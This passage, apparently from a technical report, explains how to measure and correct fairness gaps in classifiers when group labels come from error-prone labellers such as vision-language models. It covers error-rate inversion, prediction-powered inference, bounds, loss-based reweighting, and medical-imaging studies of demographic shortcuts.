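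If the classifier accepts 90% of the majority and 60% of the minority, the true gap is 30 points. The 1,400 people labelled minority include 950 majority members and 450 minority members, so their acceptance rate is (950 × 0.9 + 450 × 0.6) ÷ 1,400, or 80.4%. The rate for people labelled majority is 89.8%, which makes the measured gap 9.5 points. This is less than a third of the true gap, even though the labeller is 90% accurate and its errors are independent. If the two groups were equal in size, the measured gap with the same labeller would be 24 points.

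This is why Zhu and colleagues' bound must use the share of people in each labelled group who are mislabelled. Those shares are 67.9% of the people labelled minority and 0.6% of the people labelled majority. Adding the two misreading rates instead, 10% and 10%, would suggest that the gap shrinks by only a fifth.

With more than two groups, even independent errors can create a gap. LaViDa-Dream, one of the models Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested, labelled 98% of East Asian faces as East Asian, but also 84% of Southeast Asian faces. Suppose the company has 500 customers from each of these groups, and its classifier accepts 90% of White and East Asian customers but only 60% of Southeast Asian customers. Ignoring errors on other groups, LaViDa-Dream would label 910 people as East Asian, and their acceptance rate would be 76%. The audit would report a 14-point gap between White and East Asian customers,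 whose acceptance rates are actually the same. It would also have few correctly labelled Southeast Asian customers from which to measure the real gap between them and the other two groups.

Combining attributes makes the groups smaller still. Suppose 5% of the 10,000 customers are over 70 and 5% are Southeast Asian, and that the two attributes are unrelated. Only 25 customers are both. If the labeller misreads 10% of people on each attribute, and the two kinds of mistake are also unrelated, it will label 196 people as Southeast Asian and over 70, of whom only about 20 are both. If the classifier refused all 25 customers who are actually in the group and accepted 90% of everyone else, the measured acceptance rate for the group would still be 81%.

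## Correcting a fairness gap measured with inferred labels

An auditor who knows how often a labeller misclassifies each group can often estimate the true gap from the one measured with inferred labels. But those error rates can be hard to find out. If the company can neither measure them nor ask some customers which group they belong to, it may only be able to report a range of possible gaps.

### Inverting known error rates

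Take the earlier audited model, which approves 60% of 1,000 people in group A and 40% of 1,000 in group B. The labeller misreads 10% of A and 20% of B, and its errors are independent of the decisions. The measured approval rates are 56.4% for people labelled A, of whom 18.2% really belong to B, and 42.2% for people labelled B, of whom 11.1% really belong to A. If a and b are the true approval rates, then

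0.564 = 0.818a + 0.182b

0.422 = 0.111a + 0.889b

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.141 = 0.707(a − b), allowing for rounding. The true gap, a − b, is therefore 20 percentage points, and substituting it back gives approval rates of 60% and 40%.

Dividing by 0.707 also makes the margin of error about 1.4 times as large. With 2,000 people, the 95% margin grows from 4.4 points to 6.2, or to about 6.8 if the auditor estimated the error rates by checking 100 people with each label. If the labeller were so weak that 40% of the people with each label belonged to the other group, the auditor would have to divide by 0.2, which would make the margin five times as large.

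Using error rates from another dataset can make the correction badly wrong. In the earlier example with 9,500 majority and 500 minority customers, the labeller misread 10% of each group, and the measured gap was 9.5 points instead of 30. On a test set with equal groups, 10% of the people with each label would be wrongly labelled. An auditor who used that rate for the company's customers would divide 9.5 by 0.8 and report a gap of 11.8 points. But 68% of the customers labelled minority belong to the majority, so the correct divisor is 0.316.

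It is safer to borrow the misreading rates, meaning the share of each true group that the labeller gets wrong, and work with counts. If xᵢ is the true number of approved people in group *i*, and Mᵢⱼ is the share of them that the labeller assigns to group *j*, then

approved people labelled j = x₁M₁ⱼ + x₂M₂ⱼ + … + xₖMₖⱼ

In the example with 1,000 people in each group, 620 approved people are labeled A and 380 are labeled B. Solving 620 = 0.9x₁ + 0.2x₂ and 380 = 0.1x₁ + 0.8x₂ gives the true numbers of approved people, x₁ = 600 in group A and x₂ = 400 in group B. Solving the equations again with the label counts for all customers, not just those approved, gives the group sizes. Misreading rates don't depend on group sizes, but they can change with the camera, the crop or the customers' ages.

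When errors depend on the decision, the auditor needs separate misreading rates for approved and refused people. Suppose again that all 200 misread members of B were refused, so that the measured gap was −2.0 points. Correcting with the overall misreading rates gives −2.9 points, which is further from the true gap of 20 points. Among approved people, however, the labeller misread 10% of A and nobody in B. Applying those rates to the 540 approved people labelled A and the 460 labelled B gives the true counts of 600 and 400. Zhu and colleagues prove that a correction with separate rates is exact for any number of groups, provided the rates are right and the equations have a single solution.

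Celis, Huang and colleagues use the same inversion to train fair classifiers in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2021). They assume that the labeller is right about more than half of every group, which guarantees a single solution. They note that in practice the error rates may have to be estimated from a small sample with true labels. Many vision-language models don't meet that accuracy assumption for race. LaViDa-Dream, for example, recognised 5% of Southeast Asian faces. If the company had 500 Southeast Asian customers, the corrected approval rate would be based on about 25 of them, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

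### Estimating error rates from three labellers

Zhu and colleagues estimate the error rates without any reference labels, by counting how often three labellers agree. Let p be the true share of people in group A, u the share of A that each labeller labels A, and v the share of B that it labels A. If the labellers have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently of one another within each group, then

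share labelled A by one labeller = pu + (1 − p)v

share labelled A by two given labellers = pu² + (1 − p)v²

share labelled A by all three = pu³ + (1 − p)v³

If the three shares are 55%, 42.5% and 36.85%, the solution is p = 50%, u = 90% and v = 20%, which are the figures for the labeller above. The only other solution swaps the two groups, and the auditor can rule it out by assuming that the labellers do better than chance. Two labellers would give only two equations for three unknowns, so the method needs a third.

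The auditor can solve the equations separately for approved and refused people, so the labellers' errors don't have to be independent of the audited model's decisions. Zhu and colleagues tried this version and a simpler one with a single set of error rates for everybody.

On COMPAS, with three name-based labellers, the simpler version reduced the error in the seven models' gaps from 41–51% to 11–31%. The version with separate rates left an error of 15–45%, which for two models was slightly worse than no correction. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the labellers' mistakes were not independent within the smaller sets of records.

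For the decision tree, the true gap was 24.2 points, the uncorrected gap 13.6 and the corrected gap 18.8. The correction brought the estimate closer to the true gap but did not fix the misranking described earlier.

On CelebA, Zhu and colleagues had only one gender labeller. For each photograph, they simulated the other two by using its labels for the two most similar photographs, assuming that similar faces belong to people of the same gender. In their main set-up, using separate rates reduced the error in the gap from 15% to 7%, but using a single set of rates raised it to 22%.

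The correction looked much better when 40% of the labels were flipped at random, reducing the error from 78% to 9% with a single set of rates and to 20% with separate rates. This test favours the method because random flips are independent by construction. Even so, the result depended on which face-recognition model was used to pick the similar photographs. With OpenFace, the error with separate rates was 117%.

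Zhu and colleagues also present inaccurate labellers as a way to protect privacy. If a company flips each gender label with a probability of 40%, the label "female" is at most 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely for a woman as for a man. Someone who considered either gender equally likely before seeing the label could be at most 60% sure afterwards. Under differential privacy, a standard way to measure such leaks, the privacy loss is ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

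That guarantee comes from the deliberate noise. Ordinary inaccuracy doesn't protect everyone, because a labeller that is right 69% of the time on average may nearly always be right about people with certain surnames. Three independently flipped labels also reveal more than one does. If all three were "female", the observer could be up to 77% sure. The noise would limit the damage if the labels leaked, but the company could still look customers up because it has the photographs and the accurate labeller.

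### Whether labellers make independent mistakes

The correction could fail if the company used three vision-language models as its three labellers. If all three called every dark photograph male, like the labeller in the earlier example, they would agree on every photograph. The equations would then give error rates of zero and leave the wrong gap uncorrected.

Research suggests that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and much more strongly when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Taking a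 majority vote therefore does not remove the need to correct labellers' errors.

Both studies used text questions, so the correlation between models' errors may differ for faces. But image models can also make the same errors, because many learn from similar web images and some share components. Phi-4, one of the models Elobaid tested, and the gender classifier that Girrbach and colleagues built both use versions of SigLIP to process images. Phi-4 and Qwen come from different companies, yet each answered "60" for nearly two thirds of the people over 70.

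Models that fail on the same group can still make independent mistakes about individuals within it. But all three of Elobaid's open models almost never recognised the darkest skin type. This breaks the method's other condition, because the equations don't work when a labeller so rarely recognises a group.

Zhu and colleagues suggest checking independence roughly with a chi-squared test on the labellers' answers. The answers alone would not help much here, because accurate labellers agree mostly because they are right. A useful test would check whether labellers agree more often than independent labellers would among people who truly belong to the same group, which requires some true labels. A better safeguard is to use labellers that rely on different information, such as a photograph, a first name and an address.

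### Adding a small self-reported sample

Asking some customers for their group avoids these assumptions, but a small sample gives an imprecise answer. With 200 people in each group and approval rates of 60% and 40%, the 95% margin of error on the 20-point gap is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200) = 9.6 points

Inferred labels for the other customers can narrow this margin. The general approach, called prediction-powered inference, combines many cheap predictions with a few true values. Its standard form assumes that only the outcome is missing and that everything used to explain it, including the person's group, is known, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out. In a fairness test with inferred labels, the decision is known and the group is missing. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform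 Sampling*, cover this case with an estimator called predict-then-debias:

corrected gap = inferred-label gap among the other customers + (self-reported gap in the sample − inferred-label gap in the sample)

Suppose the inferred labels give a gap of 14.1 points among the other customers. In the sample, the gap is 22 points by self-report and 15 by inferred label, so the inferred labels understate it by 7 points. Adding 7 to 14.1 gives a corrected estimate of 21.1 points.

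Kluger and colleagues also put a weight on the inferred-label gaps and choose it to minimise the variance. For a single number such as a gap, and a random sample, the result is

variance with inferred labels ÷ variance of the sample alone = 1 − (1 − π)ρ²

In this formula, π is the share of customers in the sample, and ρ is the correlation between each person's influence on the gap under self-reported labels and under inferred labels. If the inferred labels are perfect, ρ is 1. The table applies the formula to 400 self-reports from 20,000 customers, assuming two groups of equal size and labelling errors independent of the decisions.

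| Labeller | Margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|
| None (sample alone) | ±9.6 points |
| Misreads 40% of each group | ±9.4 points |
| Misreads 10% of A and 20% of B | ±7.0 points |
| Misreads 3% of each group | ±3.6 points |

Labels from the labeller that misreads 10% and 20% add about as much information as 360 extra self-reports, and labels from the one that misreads 3% add about as much as 2,500. Labels as noisy as those Zhu and colleagues recommend for privacy add almost no information.

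The weight matters when the labeller is poor. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025) shows that, for a simple average, the unweighted estimate is more precise than one from the sample alone only if the predictions correlate strongly enough with the truth. With the labeller that misreads 40% of each group, the unweighted estimate's margin of error would be about 12 points, wider than if the inferred labels were ignored.

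Kluger and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals are valid in large samples, however bad the predictions are. They calculate the intervals by resampling the data at random many times and repeating the estimate each time. In one experiment, they estimated how night-time lights relate to house prices, using satellite predictions of the lights for 38,500 places and accurate measurements for 1,500. Estimates from the predictions alone consistently overstated the relationship. Estimates from the 1,500 measurements alone were right on average but varied so much that they sometimes missed by more than the prediction-only estimates did. Estimates that combined both sources were close to the truth on average and varied less.

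The guarantee requires a sample with known selection probabilities, and those of volunteers are unknown. If refused members of B were half as likely to answer as everyone else, the self-reported gap would be about 3 points instead of 20. Adding the inferred labels without a weight would raise the estimate to 15, only slightly closer to the true gap than the uncorrected 14.1. LinkedIn's voluntary survey had this kind of problem. A company that wants to measure perceived race can avoid it by having observers label a random sample of photographs, which does not depend on anyone replying.

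Inferred labels can also help a company decide whom to ask. If 5% of customers belong to a minority, a random sample of 400 includes about 20 of them. If the company instead uses the labeller from the earlier example and sends half of its 400 requests to people labelled minority, it reaches about 65 minority customers. It then has to weight the answers to correct for the uneven selection, and Kluger and colleagues' method allows this weighting.

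*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) presents "Infairness", a method that fills in missing outcomes rather than missing group labels. In audits of health records and medical images, it cut the variance of the estimates by about half compared with using only the cases that had known outcomes. It would suit a hospital that knows its patients' sex but has few confirmed diagnoses. The identity-check company could use it to supplement a small number of staff verdicts, but it would first have to find out customers' groups some other way.

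### Probabilities instead of fixed labels

A labeller's probabilities contain more information than its labels, but using them as weights doesn't always help. In the running example, the auditor could count everyone labelled A as 81.8% A and everyone labelled B as 11.1% A. The weighted gap would be 9.9 points, further from the true gap of 20 points than the 14.1 points from fixed labels. Weighting had a similar effect on COMPAS, leaving errors of 58% to 67%.

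Another option is to fit a straight line that predicts the decision from the probability of belonging to A. The line's slope estimates the gap. Here the slope is 0.141 ÷ 0.707, or 20 points, the same answer as inverting the error rates.

Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, show how the two estimates relate to the true gap. If D is the true gap, Ŷ the decision, A equals 1 for members of group A and 0 for others, and q is the estimated probability of membership, then

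weighted gap = D − (average covariance of Ŷ and A among people with the same q) ÷ (variance of A)

slope = D + (average covariance of Ŷ and q within each true group) ÷ (variance of q)

The weighted estimate is exact if group makes no difference to the decision among people with the same inferred probability. The slope is exact if, within each group, the decision does not vary with that probability. If the covariance between group and decision among people with the same probability has the same sign as the covariance between probability and decision within groups, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

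A small sample with known groups is enough to check the signs of the covariances. In the case where all the misread members of B were refused, the weighted gap is −1.4 points and the slope is −2.9, so the true gap of 20 lies far outside the range between them. The sample would reveal this problem by showing that the covariances have opposite signs. Members of A do better than members of B with the same label, but within B, people labelled A do worse than those labelled B.

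Elzayn and colleagues tested this on models that predict voter turnout in six American states, comparing Black voters with everyone else. They had race probabilities based on names and addresses for 150,000 people per state, and used the true race of 1% of them to check the signs. Allowing for sampling error, the range always contained the true gap, and it almost always showed which group did better.

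Like Chen and colleagues' proof, the formulas assume correct probabilities, so CLIP's scores would need adjusting against true labels first.

### Upper and lower bounds

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, study what an auditor can learn about a fairness gap without knowing how errors in the inferred labels relate to decisions. They assume the auditor has one dataset with proxies and decisions and another with proxies and true groups, but cannot link the people in them. They prove that, unless the proxies perfectly predict the group or the decision, more than one gap is consistent with the data, however many records there are. The auditor can still calculate the largest and smallest of these gaps.

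In the running example, 1,100 people are labelled A. Of these, 900 belong to A, 200 belong to B, and 620 were approved. Between 420 and 620 of those approved belong to A, because at most 200 can belong to B. Of the 900 people labelled B, 100 belong to A and 380 were approved, so between 0 and 100 of those approved belong to A. Across both labels, the model approved between 420 and 720 members of A. It approved 1,000 people in total, so it approved between 280 and 580 members of B.

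smallest gap = 42% − 58% = −16 points

largest gap = 72% − 28% = 44 points

An audit with this 85% accurate labeller therefore can't show which group the model favours without further assumptions. With a labeller that mislabels 3% of each group, the same calculation puts the gap between 13 and 25 points. So bounds can be useful for gender in clear photographs, but are likely to be too wide for race.

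Kallus and colleagues calculated bounds for about 14,900 American mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies for race. The bounds always contained the true gap, but they were wide and always included zero. Adding income to county barely narrowed them. On the voter data, Elzayn and colleagues used a few true labels to get ranges that were 3.8 times narrower on average than bounds of this kind.

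Stronger proxies gave clearer results in a study of software that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Genetic variants predicted both race and the right dose well. The bounds showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, the software was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to other patients.

### Choosing a correction

If the company can get true labels for a random sample of customers, it should combine them with the inferred labels. A few hundred are enough to start with, and the margin of error will show whether it needs more. If the law or customers' reluctance prevents this, the next best option is to correct the gap using misreading rates measured on a similar set of photographs. This requires that the labeller recognises most members of every group and that its errors don't depend on the decisions. The second condition is doubtful for an identity check.

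Using three labellers is worth trying when the company also has names and addresses, but not when all three are models given the same face image. A lender that already has BISG probabilities can calculate the weighted gap and the slope with almost no extra work, and a small sample can show whether the true gap lies between them. An auditor who has no true labels for the company's customers and no basis for assumptions about the labeller's errors should publish the bounds, even if they include zero.

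## Training and testing image classifiers with inferred labels

Inferred labels can also help a company close a fairness gap it has measured. Many methods for training a fairer classifier require a group label for each person, so that training can focus on the groups on which the classifier performs poorly. In experiments on faces, wrong labels did little harm to this kind of training. But those experiments considered one attribute at a time and tested the resulting classifiers with true labels, which a company may not have.

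### Sampling each group by its loss

Zhang and Chunara's method first has CLIP, LLaVA-NeXT or GPT-4o label every training image with a sensitive attribute, such as gender. It then groups the images by the inferred label and the target, which is what the classifier is supposed to learn to predict. If the target is blond hair, the four groups are blond women, other women, blond men and other men.

Blond men are rare in CelebA, so a classifier can do well overall by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair. It will then be wrong about many blond men. To counter this, the method draws more training images from groups with a high average loss. For a yes-or-no target, an image's loss is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.1 if p is 90% and about 0.9 if p is 41%. If Lᵢ is the average loss of group *i*, the group's weight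 is

wᵢ = Lᵢ ÷ (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ)

In the first round of training, this weight is the probability of drawing an image from the group. In later rounds, the method blends the new weight with the previous probability:

new probability = 0.3 × new weight + 0.7 × previous probability

The table shows the first round for an invented set of 10,000 images.

| Group | Images | Average loss | Share of draws |
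|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 1,500 | 0.20 | 16% |
| Other women | 4,000 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Blond men | 100 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Other men | 4,400 | 0.05 | 4% |

If a round draws 10,000 images, it uses each photograph of a blond man 72 times on average. Zhang and Chunara randomly flip the images and alter their colours, which makes it harder for the classifier to memorise a few faces. The blending prevents sudden swings in a group's share of the draws. If the weight for blond men fell to 50% in the second round, their share would fall only to 65%.

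Zhang and Chunara trained a small image classifier three times in each set-up. They compared their method with ordinary training and with four methods that need no group labels. The table gives the worst-group accuracy in per cent. Each group is a combination of attribute and target, such as blond men.

| Target and sensitive attribute | Ordinary training | Best method without group labels | CLIP labels | LLaVA-NeXT labels | GPT-4o labels |
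|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, gender (CelebA) | 55.2 | 82.3 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 |
| Gender, age (UTKFace) | 86.4 | 87.9 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 91.6 |
| Race, gender (UTKFace) | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 88.2 |
| Age, race (UTKFace) | 76.9 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 79.5 | 79.8 |

On CelebA, the method raised worst-group accuracy by as much as 33 percentage points. A method that only clusters similar images had already gained 27 points, so the inferred labels added about 6. Average accuracy over the four groups also rose, from 84.5% to 91.9%.

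The gains on UTKFace were smaller because ordinary training left less room for improvement. With race as the target, the method beat the best alternative by at most 0.2 points, less than the variation between training runs.

Neither the choice of labeller nor the blending setting mattered much. On CelebA, four blending settings gave worst-group accuracies between 86.6% and 88.1%. Zhang and Chunara appear to have chosen the 0.3 setting by comparing the results they report, which would make their method look slightly better than it is. But even the worst setting beat the best method without group labels.

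### Why wrong labels did little harm

Zhang and Chunara argue that the vision-language model and the classifier mostly make mistakes on different people. A classifier that has learned to associate blond hair with women makes most of its mistakes on blond men who look clearly male, and the vision-language model can label these men's gender most easily. It may mislabel a man whose face looks ambiguous, but the classifier is less likely to get his hair colour wrong because of his gender.

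The sampling also tolerates some labelling errors. Suppose the labeller misreads 5% of women and 5% of men in the invented set. The group labelled "blond men" would then contain 95 blond men and 75 blond women, so 44% of its images would be mislabelled. The group's average loss would drop to 0.59, and blond men would make up about 35% of the draws instead of 72%, which is still far more than their 1% share of the images.

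Zhang and Chunara tested the effect of label errors on UTKFace, using the inferred labels that matched the true groups least well, CLIP's for age (adjusted Rand index 0.45) and LLaVA-NeXT's for race (0.51). For two age groups of equal size, 0.45 corresponds to about 16 errors per 100 faces. They then corrected randomly chosen wrong labels in increasing numbers until every label was right. Worst-group accuracy was higher than with ordinary training at every level of correction, and the uncorrected labels worked about as well as perfect ones.

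This experiment shows that better labels would hardly have helped on UTKFace. It doesn't show how bad labels can get before the method fails, because Zhang and Chunara removed errors but never added any. The method also gained only about 3 points when age was the target and race the sensitive attribute, so label errors had little gain to reduce.

The argument about clear-looking people also depends on why the classifier fails. It holds when the classifier has learned a false association, as with blond hair and gender. The identity-check company may have a different problem, because dark photographs can cause errors in both its classifier and its labeller. The customers with the highest losses would then be put in the wrong group, and the extra sampling would miss some of them. A labeller that labels nearly all Southeast Asian customers as East Asian would also be a problem, because the method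 could not treat Southeast Asian customers as a separate group.

Zhang and Chunara handled one attribute at a time and left combinations to future work. Combining two genders, two age groups, seven races and two targets would make 56 groups, some with very few images. However, in a test on medical reports, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) found in *FairLLaVA* that correcting for a single attribute typically improved a combined score of fairness and quality for that attribute but lowered it for the others.

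### Choosing and testing the trained classifier

The method may still need some true labels. During training, Zhang and Chunara saved the version of the classifier with the highest average accuracy over groups on validation images. If they defined those groups with true labels, a company without such labels could not copy the procedure exactly. They selected classifiers this way for every method, so the comparison between methods is still fair.

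*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that large vision-language models have higher average accuracy but still perform unequally across groups. Making the models larger usually helped less than changing their architecture or how they were trained.

Using the same labeller for training and testing is riskier. Suppose the company retrains its classifier and tests it on 100 Latino customers, of whom the labeller recognises 50. Training concentrated on people like those 50, so the classifier is right for 95% of them but only 75% of the other 50, which makes its true accuracy for Latino customers 85%. The labeller also wrongly labels 30 other customers Latino, and the classifier is right for 95% of those. Testing with the inferred labels would therefore give an accuracy of 95%, because the labeller misses the same kinds of Latino customers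 in testing as it did in training. The company would do better to use any true labels it can get for the test set.

### Training with a guarantee

Sampling by loss doesn't promise that the classifier will meet any particular fairness standard. Celis and colleagues instead look for the most accurate classifier that satisfies a fairness constraint, and they correct the constraint for labelling errors. For acceptance rates, the constraint is

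lowest acceptance rate of any group ÷ highest acceptance rate of any group ≥ τ

Setting τ to 0.8 gives the "80% rule", a common test for unequal treatment. A ratio test is stricter than a difference test when acceptance rates are low. For example, rates of 2% and 4% differ by only 2 percentage points, but their ratio is 0.5.

The constraint needs correcting because a classifier can meet the 80% rule on inferred labels while failing it on true ones. The earlier labeller misreads 10% of group A and 20% of group B. Suppose a classifier accepts 600 of 1,000 people in A and 450 of 1,000 in B. The true ratio of acceptance rates is 0.75, so the classifier fails the rule. By inferred label, it accepts 630 of 1,100 people in A (57.3%) and 420 of 900 in B (46.7%), a ratio of 0.81, so training with the uncorrected constraint could settle on it. Celis and colleagues correct the constraint by inverting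 the error rates, which recovers the true counts of 600 and 450 and rules the classifier out.

They prove that, with high probability, the trained classifier is nearly as accurate as the best fair classifier and nearly satisfies the fairness constraint for the true groups. The proof assumes that the error rates are known and that each label is wrong at random, with a probability that depends only on the true group. It also assumes that the best fair classifier gives positive decisions to a reasonable number of people in every group.

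The guarantee becomes less exact as the labels get noisier. Celis and colleagues measure the noise with a number M. To calculate it, they invert the matrix of error rates, add up the absolute values in each row and take the largest sum. M is the largest factor by which the inversion can magnify an error in the counts. It is 1.06 for a labeller that misreads 3% of each of two groups, 1.43 for the labeller above and 5 for one that misreads 40% of each group.

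Celis and colleagues describe a simpler, earlier correction for two groups, which tightens the permitted gap to allow for noise in the labels. If the groups are equally large and the labeller above makes independent errors, the measured gap is 70.7% of the true gap. Training would then have to keep the measured gap below about 3.5 percentage points to keep the true gap below 5.

Celis and colleagues tested their method on American census records and on COMPAS, after randomly changing some of the sex or race labels. In most cases, the classifiers were fairer than unconstrained ones and lost little accuracy. They usually balanced fairness and accuracy better than those trained with other methods designed for noisy labels. However, random changes favour the method, as they did in Zhu and colleagues' tests, and the guarantee would not cover a labeller that makes most of its mistakes on dark photographs.

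A later version of Zhang and Chunara's paper, retitled *Configurable Fairness*, targets specific fairness measures. It argues that methods which emphasise high-loss images have no direct connection to any particular measure, an objection that also applies to the paper's original method. In the new version, a vision-language model estimates how relevant the sensitive attribute is to each image, and each fairness measure has its own loss function. A company can therefore train for the measure it cares about, such as equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that concerns people who deserve acceptance. Zhang and Chunara report better results than existing methods on several image datasets.

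### Medical images

Hospitals often lack group labels too, because many public collections of medical images omit patients' demographic data. A radiologist cannot supply missing race labels by looking at the X-rays, but a model often can. *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Gichoya and colleagues, which showed that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. It was hard to tell which part of an image revealed race. According to Bhosale and colleagues, the predictions remained accurate even when the images were degraded.

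People don't perceive race in an X-ray, so self-report is the natural reference label, though it can be coarse. The race labels for CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, include Hispanic patients in the other racial groups, so a labeller trained on those labels could not identify Latino patients.

Askari and Golnari measured how much demographic information three existing models capture by training simple classifiers on the models' embeddings of CheXpert images. They evaluated the classifiers by the area under the curve (AUC), which for two groups is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen member of one group higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

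| Model | Trained on | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Scientific images with text | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

BiomedCLIP, the only vision-language model of the three, captured the least. DINOv2 is not a medical model, yet its embeddings revealed sex almost perfectly.

### Groups without names

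Queiroz, Anjos and Berton (2024), in *Using Backbone Foundation Model for Evaluating Fairness in Chest Radiography*, looked for groups without training a classifier for any attribute. They computed embeddings of chest X-rays with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to specific tasks. They then reduced each embedding to two numbers and used an algorithm to find clusters of similar images. The algorithm found 15 clusters in CheXpert and 22 in a collection from the American National Institutes of Health (NIH).

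Some clusters separated the sexes well. Two CheXpert clusters had similar age profiles, but one was 2% female and the other 98%. Other clusters were evenly mixed.

Age was much harder to infer. In the NIH images, only children up to 15 stood out clearly, and no cluster represented people over 70. An auditor who compared clusters would probably miss a failure that affected only the oldest patients. The algorithm also left a quarter of the CheXpert images without a cluster.

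Queiroz and colleagues then drew equal numbers of images from each cluster. In a random sample of CheXpert, the shares of men and women differed by 9.2 percentage points, and sampling by cluster reduced the difference to 4.7. In the NIH images, it fell from 6.4 points to 0.2. These figures measure only the balance of the samples, so they don't show that a classifier trained on those samples would diagnose women and men more equally.

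Balancing the training data by group size may not be enough to make a model equally accurate across groups. Bhosale and colleagues tested models that write reports on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, an American collection. White patients were the largest racial group, but no model performed best for them. Results were almost always best for Black patients, who were less than half as numerous. When they balanced the training data by group size, the largest racial gap in one measure of report accuracy rose from 6.2 points to 7.7. Sampling by loss might work better because it depends on how well the model performs for a group instead of the group's size.

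### Predicted labels for medical training

FairLLaVA, Bhosale and colleagues' own method, trains a report-writing model and a small classifier together. The classifier learns to predict the patient's age, sex and race from the model's internal representation, and the training penalises the model for representations that make this possible. On MIMIC-CXR, the largest gap between age groups in the same accuracy measure fell from 20.0 points to 5.6, and the racial gap fell from 6.2 to 3.5. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 29.8 to 28.5. But on another measure, which counts clinically significant errors, the racial gap widened from 8.0 to 10.0.

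The method needs demographic labels for training, and many hospitals' records are incomplete. Bhosale and colleagues suggest predicting the missing labels with existing software, which they tested on two collections it had not been trained on. The AUC for sex was 0.95 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.98 on PadChest, a Spanish collection. The AUC for race was 0.89 on MIMIC-CXR. The average error in age was 6 to 7 years. When ages were grouped into three bands, the software chose the correct band for 73% of patients in one collection and 80% in the other.

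Bhosale and colleagues conclude that predicted labels effectively solve the problem of missing ones. The results support this for sex but less so for age, since up to about a quarter of patients would enter training in the wrong age band. The AUC of 0.89 for race also doesn't measure how often the software mislabels each racial group. The test covers only the accuracy of the labels. Researchers would have to train FairLLaVA on predicted labels to find out whether it still narrows the gaps.

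### Whether a model uses what it encodes

A model encodes an attribute if someone can recover it from the model's embeddings, but the model's diagnoses may not depend on that attribute. A common test of dependence is to erase the attribute from the embeddings, retrain a simple disease classifier on what remains and measure how much accuracy it loses. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap*, points out that a loss has two possible explanations. If the erased attribute is age, the classifier may have used it as a shortcut, for example by treating any old-looking eye as likely to have glaucoma. Or glaucoma and ageing may change the eye in similar ways, so that erasing the signs of age also erases signs of the disease.

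Sharma separates the explanations by pairing each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and nearly the same age. Within these pairs, age and sex no longer help predict the disease, so a shortcut should stop working. Overlapping signs of age and disease would still be there, and erasing them should still reduce accuracy. Because erasing anything can cost a little accuracy, the test subtracts a baseline:

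excess cost = AUC lost by erasing age and sex − average AUC lost by erasing randomly reassigned ages and sexes

The test applied six models to retinal photographs and chest X-rays. In PAPILA, a glaucoma dataset in which the healthy people were younger than the patients, erasing age and sex lowered the AUC by 0.03 to 0.09. The loss disappeared after Sharma matched 79 pairs by age. The classifiers still detected glaucoma in the matched eyes, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.80, so they had learned real signs of the disease as well as the shortcut of using age.

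For enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, matching by age alone left an excess cost of up to 0.008, which disappeared when Sharma also matched by sex. With age matching alone, Sharma would have mistaken a shortcut based on sex for a biological overlap between ageing and disease.

Sharma concludes that a shortcut best explains every loss. The evidence is fairly good for large effects, because the test detected overlaps that Sharma had planted in the embeddings. But the test can't reliably detect an excess loss below 0.005. The weaker overlap planted in the retinal embeddings produced an excess of only 0.004, so the test could miss a small real overlap.

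Adapting a model to a dataset can strengthen a shortcut without a visible change in accuracy. When Sharma fine-tuned a retinal model on PAPILA, its AUC for glaucoma stayed the same, but the correlation between age and the glaucoma score in healthy eyes nearly doubled. A hospital could check for this using only the model's scores and patients' diagnoses and recorded ages. The ages would need to be recorded because an age inferred from the same eye might be too high for the same reason as the glaucoma score.

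Erasing age can also make diagnosis fairer. Askari and Golnari measured how often a classifier called sick patients healthy in CheXpert. With BiomedCLIP's embeddings, this error was 16.7 percentage points more common in patients under 40 than in the largest age group. Erasing age, sex and race together reduced the gap to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 points to 10.1. The diagnostic AUC fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO. With BiomedCLIP, the error rate for patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the largest group's to 3.5 points above it. The gap between Black and White patients also shrank, but the estimate was too uncertain to rely on.

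These experiments used recorded attributes, and erasure might work less well with inferred labels. Sharma's version erases the direction of the difference between the average embeddings of two groups, such as women and men. A labeller that uses the same X-ray makes its mistakes on women whose images look male and men whose images look female, which would shift this direction towards the cues the labeller relies on. Labelling errors unrelated to the embeddings within each sex would shrink the difference without changing its direction, so the erasure would remove the same information.

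### Whether a model exposes its training patients

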